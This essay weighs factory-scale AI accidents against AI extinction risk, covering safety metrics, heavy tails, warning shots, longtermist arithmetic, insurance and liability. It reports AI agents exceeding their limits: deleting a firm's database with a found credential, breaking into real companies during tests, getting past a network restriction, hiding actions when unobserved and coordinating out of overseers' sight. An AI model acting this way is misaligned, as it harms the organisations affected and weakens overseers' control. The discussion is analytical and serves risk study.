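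The total number of accidents can also fall while the risk of a large one rises. Suppose a chemical plant records 300 minor events a year, of which 290 are slips and cuts and 10 are reactor upsets that hurt nobody. Better shoes and gloves halve the slips and cuts to 145, while neglected maintenance doubles the upsets to 20. The total falls by 45%, to 165, but twice as many events could have led to an explosion. A count of injuries alone would leave out the upsets and show a larger improvement.

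### The Texas City refinery explosion

Something similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. That is well inside the moderate range. The main account is the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

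That morning, operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours with the drain valve shut, contrary to the start-up procedure. The liquid was normally about two metres deep. A miscalibrated gauge showed less than three metres and falling when the depth was actually 48 metres, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007). One high-level alarm had sounded in the early hours, but a second failed.

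The tower overflowed into a pipe running down its side. The weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the bottom of the pipe until three relief valves opened, as designed. They sent the liquid to a drum with a chimney open to the air, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off the vapour. Nearly a tanker-load shot out of the chimney in under two minutes and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum.

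BP's injury figures had given little sign of danger. In July 2004, managers at the refinery told the head of BP's refining business that they had their "best ever" injury rate. Yet the refinery's process-safety manager calculated that the site had caused over 90% of the losses from fires, explosions and leaks across all BP refineries so far that year. Leaks and other escapes of material had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, but this barely affected the injury rate because BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

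Earlier problems with the equipment that exploded had also been warnings. The same chimney had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and the refinery's owners investigated at most three of them. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of start-ups. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". A BP vice-president later told investigators that executives had considered intervening but did not because injury rates had improved.

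The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries but was not asked to find the cause of the explosion. It found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe, and that this had given the company false confidence. Other companies also relied on injury rates in this way.

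The small events that gave warning of the explosion were leaks and overfilled towers rather than cuts and falls. The Buncefield explosion nine months later also began with an overflow, which suggests that BP could have learned more from overfilled vessels at another site than from minor injuries at its own.

### What to count in an automated factory

The robot injuries in American and Ohio records are mostly ones like crushed fingers, which usually happen when someone is within reach of a moving machine. A learned controller could cause an explosion by misjudging a temperature with nobody nearby, so better cages might prevent crushed fingers without changing the risk of an explosion. Injury counts are still useful for preventing injuries, and a factory that is careless about cages may also be careless about its reactor, but a low count is poor evidence that the reactor is safe.

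A plant with a learned controller could record how often the process passes an alarm limit, how often the safety system has to shut it down, and how many shutdown triggers are suspended at any time. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommends combining these records of near misses with checks on whether the plant has done its inspections and repairs on time, because the checks can reveal a problem before anything goes wrong.

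Some events outside factories may also be informative. In April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the company's founder said the agent had found an access credential stored elsewhere in the system, with no limits on its use and no confirmation step before a deletion. No injury record would include this incident, but an agent with the same unlimited access to a chemical plant could do physical damage. The incident is therefore worth studying for plant managers, by the ASSP review's test of what could realistically happen on a repeat.

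### Heavy tails and the power law

Even a complete record of small accidents would leave the frequency of large ones uncertain, because accidents differ so much in size. On the official count, Bhopal killed about 250 times as many people as Texas City. A distribution is called *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large events account for much of the total harm.

A common example is a *power law*. If N(1) accidents each kill at least one person, the expected number that kill at least x people is

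N(x) = N(1) ÷ x^α

The exponent α determines how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. When α is 1, accidents that kill at least 100 people are a tenth as common as accidents that kill at least 10. If accidents follow a power law, their F–N curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness.

The table applies three exponents to the same 1,000 fatal accidents.

| Accidents that kill at least | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
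|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 people | 200 | 100 | 32 |
| 100 people | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 people | 8 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 people | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

An average of 0.03 means that about three in every hundred such sets of 1,000 accidents would include one that killed 1,000 people or more. The predicted number of these disasters differs by a factor of about 250 between the smallest and largest exponents.

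The exponent also determines which sizes of accident cause the most deaths overall. With α at 1, accidents that kill 10 to 99 people cause roughly as many deaths as those that kill 100 to 999, and the same holds for the next tenfold band. With α at 0.7, each band causes about twice as many deaths as the one below it, so a safety agency that wanted to save the most lives would concentrate on the largest disasters. With α at 1.5, each band causes only about a third as many deaths as the one below it, and the agency would do better to work on small accidents.

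Short records can't settle which exponent is right. Suppose a new kind of machine has caused 20 fatal accidents and none killed 100 people. The chance of such a record would be 98% if α were 1.5 and 44% if α were 0.7. The record therefore barely distinguishes between the two exponents, even though the lower one implies 250 times as many thousand-death disasters.

Using the number of deaths in every accident helps somewhat. The standard estimate of α has a typical error of about α ÷ √n, where n is the number of accidents. An estimate of 1 from 20 accidents has a 95% range of roughly 0.56 to 1.44. Over that range, the expected number of thousand-death disasters per 1,000 accidents falls from 21 to 0.05. Narrowing the range to within 0.1 of the estimate would take nearly 400 fatal accidents, far more than are on record in which learned software clearly played a part. Older accidents may also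 involve technology so different that they follow a different distribution.

Extending the line to human extinction, about eight billion deaths, doesn't give a useful estimate. For every 1,000 fatal accidents, the expected number of extinctions would be about one in 8,500 if α is 0.7, one in 8 million if α is 1, and one in 700 billion if α is 1.5. That range is too wide, and, more fundamentally, the calculation assumes that one mechanism works at every size.

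A power law fitted to small industrial accidents would probably overstate how often the largest ones happen. A plant's contents limit the harm that one accident can do, so accident frequency should drop sharply somewhere above the largest plausible release. The power law could also understate the risk of large disasters. If 1,000 plants ran the same faulty model and failed simultaneously, the disaster would be far larger than any single explosion, and its cause would be absent from the record of separate accidents. Extinction would need a different mechanism, such as an engineered disease that spreads from person to person, and factory explosions give almost no information about how likely that is.

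### The agent breaches of 2026

The 2026 incidents most relevant to future accidents hurt nobody. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

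At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of these models ran on 15 computer systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

These were real incidents for the organisations whose systems the agents entered, but at most near misses for physical harm. Breaking into a company that hosts AI models is unlikely to injure anyone, but the same behaviour could be dangerous elsewhere. If one of the 15 systems had controlled a reactor, the package might have interfered with it. The breaches also undermine any assumption by safety engineers that an agent under test can reach only the systems its testers intended.

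As of October 2026, there seemed to be no public report of an AI agent physically damaging a factory, a utility or a power grid. In early September, researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the wiki to communicate. Shortly before that news broke, human saboteurs physically attacked Germany's power infrastructure in two incidents, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026).

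A breach could also cause physical harm after a delay. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* describes a hypothetical factory where an intruder may have altered the temperature and pressure records. The machines are undamaged, but nobody can tell which parts are sound. If those parts went into brakes or aircraft, the first injury might come months later in another country, and investigators might never trace it to the intrusion.

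### Warning shots

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is a harmful but limited event that persuades people to adopt safeguards before something worse happens. The hopeful argument is that a moderate accident, such as an explosion that kills 12 people, would make governments and companies take larger dangers seriously. A warning shot can work this way only if the smaller accident happens first, investigators recognise AI's part in it, and the safeguards are in place before the larger accident.

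*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a way to respond before anyone is hurt, based on a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. It lists seven signs that people are losing control of an AI system, including deception, resistance to being shut down, and taking resources without permission. Five warning levels above a baseline of zero show how far these signs have spread.

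| Level | What has been observed |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No signs |
| 1 Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same sign |
| 3 High | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4 Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
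| 5 Emergency | Failed control, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

Ritika Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends mainly on whether people can still reverse the situation, which they can do at Level 3 but may start to lose the ability to do at Level 4.

The July breaches are hard to place on the scale. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors published it five months earlier and took no position on the current level. The agents were in tests, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into real companies. Similar behaviour at two developers fits Level 3, and a victim could reasonably call a break-in "measurable harm", one of the criteria for Level 4. It is unclear whether meeting one such criterion is enough to reach that level.

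How hard an AI system is to control is a poor guide to how much physical harm it has done. A company could switch off a learned controller that had caused a fatal explosion by mistake, whereas a deceptive agent that had hurt nobody might be much harder to control. Governments would need to track the two dangers separately, because an independent alarm protects against a controller's mistakes but may do little about an agent that can disable alarms.

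### How people respond to warnings

The 2005 Texas City refinery explosion is a useful test of the warning-shot argument because its consequences can be traced over two decades. The refinery's owners had not replaced the chimney after eight earlier releases from it. After the explosion killed 15 people, industry bodies wrote new standards on where to put trailers, how to prevent fatigue and how to measure process safety. By March 2025, 25 of the investigators' 26 recommendations had been closed successfully, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

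That is a good record, but the changes took years. The standard on measuring process safety came out in 2010, and the one on relief systems in 2014. OSHA still has not acted on the remaining recommendation, which is to make companies review the safety effects of changes such as budget cuts. The lessons also spread unevenly. Five years after Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon blowout happened at another BP site.

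The response to the 2026 breaches was much faster. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its next model. Companies will evidently accept some delay after a near miss, but the measures OpenAI took in August were not enough to prevent the September incident.

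Binding rules did not follow as quickly. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. State laws on catastrophic AI risk are binding, but legislators passed them before July, so they were not a response to the breaches.

Legal responsibility is also less clear for AI agents than it was at Texas City, where BP ran the refinery and OSHA fined it $21 million. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) says the law has no clear answer when an agent breaks into a company on its own. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) also calls the question untested. Companies that don't expect to pay for an accident have less reason to learn from a near miss.

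Deaths might well produce a stronger response than the breaches did, as happened at Texas City. But BP's refineries in 2015 were still similar to those of 2005, so a standard that took nine years to write could still prevent the next explosion. A rule for AI agents that took as long would arrive after many new generations of models.

### Failures without a smaller warning

Some large failures may happen without smaller ones to warn of them. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors think loss of control would most likely be gradual, but some of the experiments they describe suggest otherwise. In one, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It did so reliably, but when they moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it to the right-hand end, because that was what it had learned to do. The researchers could not have found this mistake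 from its training record.

Tests are also less informative if a system behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models hid their actions less often when they were aware of being evaluated. A developer could therefore see few small failures in testing and more in real use. The Hugging Face attack is partial evidence against this worry, since the agents misbehaved on a large scale during a test, but we can't tell from it how many other failures tests have missed.

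How much comfort to take from a quiet period depends on how often a dangerous system would give a warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system could cause a disaster, and that a safe system never causes a small accident. If a dangerous system would have an 80% chance of causing a small accident first, a period without one lowers the chance that the system is dangerous to

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

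If a dangerous system would have only a 20% chance of causing a small accident first, the same quiet period lowers it only to

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

Developers can raise the chance of an early warning by testing systems in unfamiliar conditions, as the researchers did when they moved the coin. For a learned controller, they could simulate a cheaper raw material or a sensor that reads too low before either occurs in the plant. Such tests would not help with conditions that nobody thinks to simulate.

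## How should factory-scale harm be weighed against extinction?

Suppose that AI systems in factories were certain to kill 100 workers a year, about three times the rough figure of 35 deaths a year for industrial robots worldwide. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. If p is the yearly probability that AI causes extinction, the two expected losses are equal when

p × 8,000,000,000 = 100

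which makes p 1 in 80 million. At any higher probability, extinction accounts for more expected deaths than the factories do, even if only people alive today count.

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament are far above that break-even point. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over that period, this is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 390,000 expected deaths each year. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such forecasts too unreliable to guide policy, but this one would have to be about 4,000 times too high before the factory deaths outweighed the expected deaths from extinction.

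### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which gives at least 10¹⁶ future lives. The break-even probability then falls to 100 ÷ 10¹⁶, or 1 in 100 trillion. By the same estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. His larger estimates, which include minds that run on computers, reach 10⁵² lives. Ord, who put the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also gives preventing extinction this kind of priority.

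Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or on whether the person already exists. He presents these premises as a simplified version of one family of moral theories and doesn't claim to have proved them. Someone who sees no moral reason to create happy people would reject the last premise and return to the earlier figure of roughly 1 in 80 million.

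The calculation also depends on the factual premises that humanity would otherwise last a very long time and that people can lower the risk. Bostrom himself treats the resulting priority as a rule of thumb, since morality has aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Suppose a foundation can either pay for safety guards on machines that would otherwise kill 100 workers or fund a project with a 1-in-10-trillion chance of preventing extinction. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the project saves 1,000 lives in expectation, so it ranks higher. But nobody could distinguish a chance that small from zero, or from an equal chance of making extinction more likely. A rival project could also rank higher just because its backers assumed a larger future population. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting tiny probabilities of vast payoffs override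 everything else, and many take this result as a reason to distrust the calculation.

One reply is that 1 in 20,000 a year is not minute, since it is twice the yearly chance of an explosion at the example plant with independent safeguards, a risk that engineers take seriously. This reply supports attention to extinction in general more than it supports any particular project, because the chance that one grant prevents extinction may still be tiny.

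Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. If the managers of 1,000 plants each dismissed a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an explosion, their plants would still average one explosion per decade between them. Bostrom compares unreliable probabilities to a cave that may contain a hungry lion, which isn't safe to enter just because the odds are unknown. He adds that when an analysis finds a tiny risk, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake can be much larger than the risk it calculated.

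These replies work well for probabilities that evidence could at least roughly support, but they are much weaker for a figure like 1 in 10 trillion, which is a guess based on another guess. It seems reasonable to give such figures almost no weight. Doing so removes much of the practical force of the argument from 10¹⁶ future lives, but it doesn't affect the comparison based on people alive today.

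### Thorstad's challenge to the value of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's moral premises for the sake of argument and disputes the size of the payoff. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

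v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

At a 20% risk per century, that is only five centuries' worth. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of survival rises by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Cutting extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth one century. The starting level doesn't matter because a risk that stays high shortens the future that prevention would protect, which offsets the added urgency it seems to give prevention.

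If later centuries are more valuable than this one, preventing extinction is worth more, but its value also falls more steeply as the estimated risk rises. Thorstad calculates the gain from cutting extinction risk by a tenth when value grows with the square of the number of centuries. The gain is 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%.

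His model can be applied to the factory comparison if a century contains about 10 billion full lives.

| What extinction destroys | Lives | Yearly probability that equals 100 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| A future with a 20% risk per century | 50 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| A future with a 0.1% risk per century | 10 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |
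| Bostrom's billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100 trillion |

So even if Thorstad's argument reduces the stakes of extinction by a factor of 200,000, 100 factory deaths a year are still not the larger problem. The argument is a much stronger objection to the claim that even a trivial reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else.

The main way to restore an astronomical value to reducing extinction risk is the *time of perils* hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Relying on it requires a reason to expect lasting safety, and surviving one dangerous technology doesn't guarantee surviving the next.

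Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also examines Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. Humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years. A reduction that sounds trivial may therefore require an enormous fall in the risk per century.

The value of a safety programme also depends on the risk of extinction from other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated, in one of their models, that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this with a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and got $7,100 to $20,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1%, the original estimate barely changed, so the result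 depends heavily on the total risk, which nobody knows well.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that advanced technology might quickly create an immense amount of welfare before extinction came. That is possible, but if the probability is very small, the argument brings back the problem of fanaticism. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that the background risk of extinction may be well below 0.1% a year, and that most existential risks would leave survivors. For example, a nuclear war might destroy civilisation without killing everyone. Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they are a better guide to dangers that would kill everyone than to those that would leave survivors.

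### The claims of particular workers

Comparing expected deaths may also be the wrong approach. A worker whose employer sends him into an unguarded machine has a serious complaint, because he could lose his life for someone else's profit. An extinction risk of 1 in 80 million a year gives each person alive a negligible complaint. On some moral views, no number of negligible complaints adds up to one as serious as the worker's. Thorstad lists doubts about adding up harms in this way among the possible objections to prioritising existential risk, along with the view that duties to people today come first.

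But nobody knows in advance which 100 workers will die. If 10 million people work near these machines, each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed by one in a year. On the superforecasters' figure, the same worker has a 1-in-20,000 chance of dying that year in an extinction caused by AI. A worker who cared only about staying alive would therefore have more reason to fear extinction than the machines. The victim's identity matters more in a rescue, when a known person is already trapped.

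The objection is stronger when it concerns duties. An employer can't leave a press unguarded and donate the money to extinction research, even if the donation would save more lives in expectation, because the employer created the danger and owes protection to the people it hired. The expected-loss comparison is better suited to uncommitted money, such as a foundation's grants or a new government research budget.

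### Where the next dollar does most good

Where to spend the next dollar depends on how much it would reduce each risk, so the larger risk isn't always the better choice. The reductions in this example are invented.

| | Factory accidents | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 390,000 |
| Use of another $1 million | Emergency stops at ten plants | Safety research |
| Reduction in risk | 2 fewer deaths | Probability falls by 1 in 10 billion |
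| Expected lives saved | 2 | 0.8 |

The factories should get this $1 million, although their total risk is almost 4,000 times smaller. The research should get the money instead if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 4 billion. The same would be true if extinction destroyed 50 billion lives, as in Thorstad's model with a 20% risk, because the research would then save five lives in expectation. Once the worst plants have emergency stops, the next ten plants may gain very little from them.

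Malaria prevention would be a better choice than either option if the donor were free to choose it. According to Thorstad, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. At that rate, $1 million could save about 200 lives.

Hours are harder to redirect than dollars because people can't easily change what they are good at. An engineer who has spent twenty years on relief valves would probably prevent more deaths by inspecting chemical plants than by studying whether language models deceive their developers. The estimate of two deaths in the example is also easier to verify, since a safety agency could check it against accident records, whereas nobody could observe a 1-in-10-billion fall in the probability of extinction.

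### Does concern about extinction crowd out other harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that attention is limited, so discussing extinction leaves less of it for existing harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences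 in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce this difference. In every group in that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

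This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about anything else. But a legislature that hires ten AI specialists has to choose what they work on, whereas a person can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up. The experiments measured opinions after people read a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. They also focused on harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so they are only indirect evidence about concern for injured factory workers.

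*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by increasing hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear, but accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

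A better test would compare budgets, inspectors' workloads and parliamentary time before and after the debate about extinction became prominent. The high thresholds in the three US state laws are weak evidence either way, since workplace inspectors already covered factory accidents.

### Could moderate harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether factory accidents and extinction can be treated as separate risks, by distinguishing two routes to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent AI system taking control of the world's resources. An *accumulative* one begins with smaller disruptions that weaken institutions over time, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

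She illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

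Part of this mechanism is plausible. A blackout does more damage if hospitals have no spare staff and people don't believe official instructions. But harms accumulate only if they do damage faster than people repair it. Suppose disruptions destroy 2% of a society's capacity to cope each year. If repairs restore only 1%, that capacity halves in about 70 years, but if they restore 3%, it doesn't decline. Accidents can also make a system stronger, as the Texas City explosion did by prompting new safety standards.

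A bigger problem is that the scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, could well be a global catastrophe by itself, so the scenario doesn't show that moderate harms are enough. Factory accidents also play almost no part in the years before the attack. Most of the earlier damage is political and economic, and a crushed worker or a wrecked bottling plant would do little to weaken a country's institutions.

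Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies collapsed without causing extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, partly because countries could trade and share vaccines. Kasirzadeh doesn't set the thresholds at which a collapse would become likely or irreversible, and she calls for computer simulations to test the idea. For now, her argument describes a possible route to such a collapse but gives no reason to assign that route any particular probability.

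In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a weaker claim that is easier to defend, which is that existing AI harms could make other existential risks worse without causing a catastrophe themselves. They don't estimate how likely this is. On their view, an attack on a water system might matter beyond its immediate victims if it made two nuclear powers more suspicious of each other, but an ordinary reactor explosion probably would not.

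### Liability and insurance for moderate harm

After the hypothetical plant explosion, which killed 12 people and caused $400 million of damage, inspectors could close the plant, courts could order payments and insurers could raise the company's premiums. These responses give other companies a reason to be careful. None would work after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Kasirzadeh proposes central controls for decisive risks, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of sector regulators to watch for harms that accumulate.

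Insurers have recently become less willing to cover AI, even for moderate harm. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI:

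| Form | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or completed work |

An insurer that adopted only CG 40 48 would therefore still cover a physical accident. CG 40 47 could exclude the plant explosion if a frontier model had been running the reactor. Whether it would exclude an explosion caused by a learned controller is less clear, because the controller sets valves instead of generating text or images. *The coverage gap* describes the definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. But courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Berkley's wording is less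 ambiguous, since it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone.

These exclusions would mostly affect people outside the company, such as neighbours and perhaps contractors, because injured employees in the United States normally claim through workers' compensation. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that many AI losses, including accidents with self-driving vehicles, still fall under ordinary policies. The law firm advises policyholders, so it has an interest in reading their cover generously.

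Cyber insurers, by contrast, have started to state that they cover AI failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The cover may be small, though. A company with $5 million of cyber insurance might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. Insurers also usually write these policies with an intruder in mind, so the cover may not apply when a company's own AI agent does the damage with valid credentials.

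An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can absorb a single loss of $400 million or $500 million, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in one widely used model. On this view, the plant explosion would be insurable unless it were one of a thousand with a shared cause.

AI developers face a similar shortage. Insurance specialists estimate that developers' legal liabilities could reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models, an eighth of the damage from the hypothetical explosion. Even a small policy can improve safety if the insurer tests the model before covering it. Some industry officials want the US government to cover part of the liability, which would help victims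 but could give developers less reason to be careful.

### Punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making companies pay for these risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals such a risk, courts could add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm that could have happened.

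Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $500 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At the US value of $13 million per life, the disaster would cost $13 trillion, far more than any company could pay. Its expected cost is $130 million. For the developer to bear that cost through the smaller accident, which happens only 1% of the time, a court would have to add

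$130 million ÷ 0.01 = $13 billion

to the $500 million in ordinary damages. A developer that expected this rule would have a reason to spend much more on safety before releasing the model.

Weil would allow these damages only where the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. An accident caused by a learned controller misreading a dirty sensor would probably not qualify, since a cleaner sensor would not help prevent extinction. An accident caused by an agent disabling a shutdown system to reach its target might qualify, because better control of such agents could prevent both the accident and extinction.

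Weil would also apply *strict liability*, under which victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. US courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, an example Weil gives in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*. His framework includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But with policies limited to around $50 million, a $13 billion award might bankrupt the developer, and a company that expects bankruptcy has little reason to care whether the award is $13 billion or $130 billion.

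Under the proposal, courts would also have to estimate the kind of probability that experts disagree about most. If the chance of disaster in the example were one in a million, the right award would be $1.3 billion. Companies might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger risk, and that would also remove warning shots. Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes basing the award largely on how closely the small harm and the uninsurable risk rise and fall together, but a court would have to estimate that too.

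Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because liability directly addresses what he sees as the core problem, that developers don't bear the full cost of the risks they create. His case is fairly strong for factory accidents, since courts have long experience of valuing deaths and damage, but weaker for extinction. A lawsuit would need a smaller accident to happen first, whereas regulators can require testing before release without waiting for one.

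### Measures that reduce both risks, and measures that don't

A shutdown system that no AI can override protects a reactor from a faulty controller and helps people stop an agent that is acting against their wishes. Strict limits on an agent's access, detailed logs and the staged release of new models also help with both. A company could justify these measures by factory accidents alone, without a precise estimate of either risk. Their value against extinction is less certain, because a highly capable AI system might find a way around safeguards that would stop today's agents.

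Other measures reduce the risk of either factory-scale harm or extinction, but not both. Storing smaller amounts of toxic gas at a plant limits the deaths from a leak but doesn't affect whether people lose control of a superintelligent system. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could help prevent an engineered pandemic, but it wouldn't stop a robot from crushing a mechanic.

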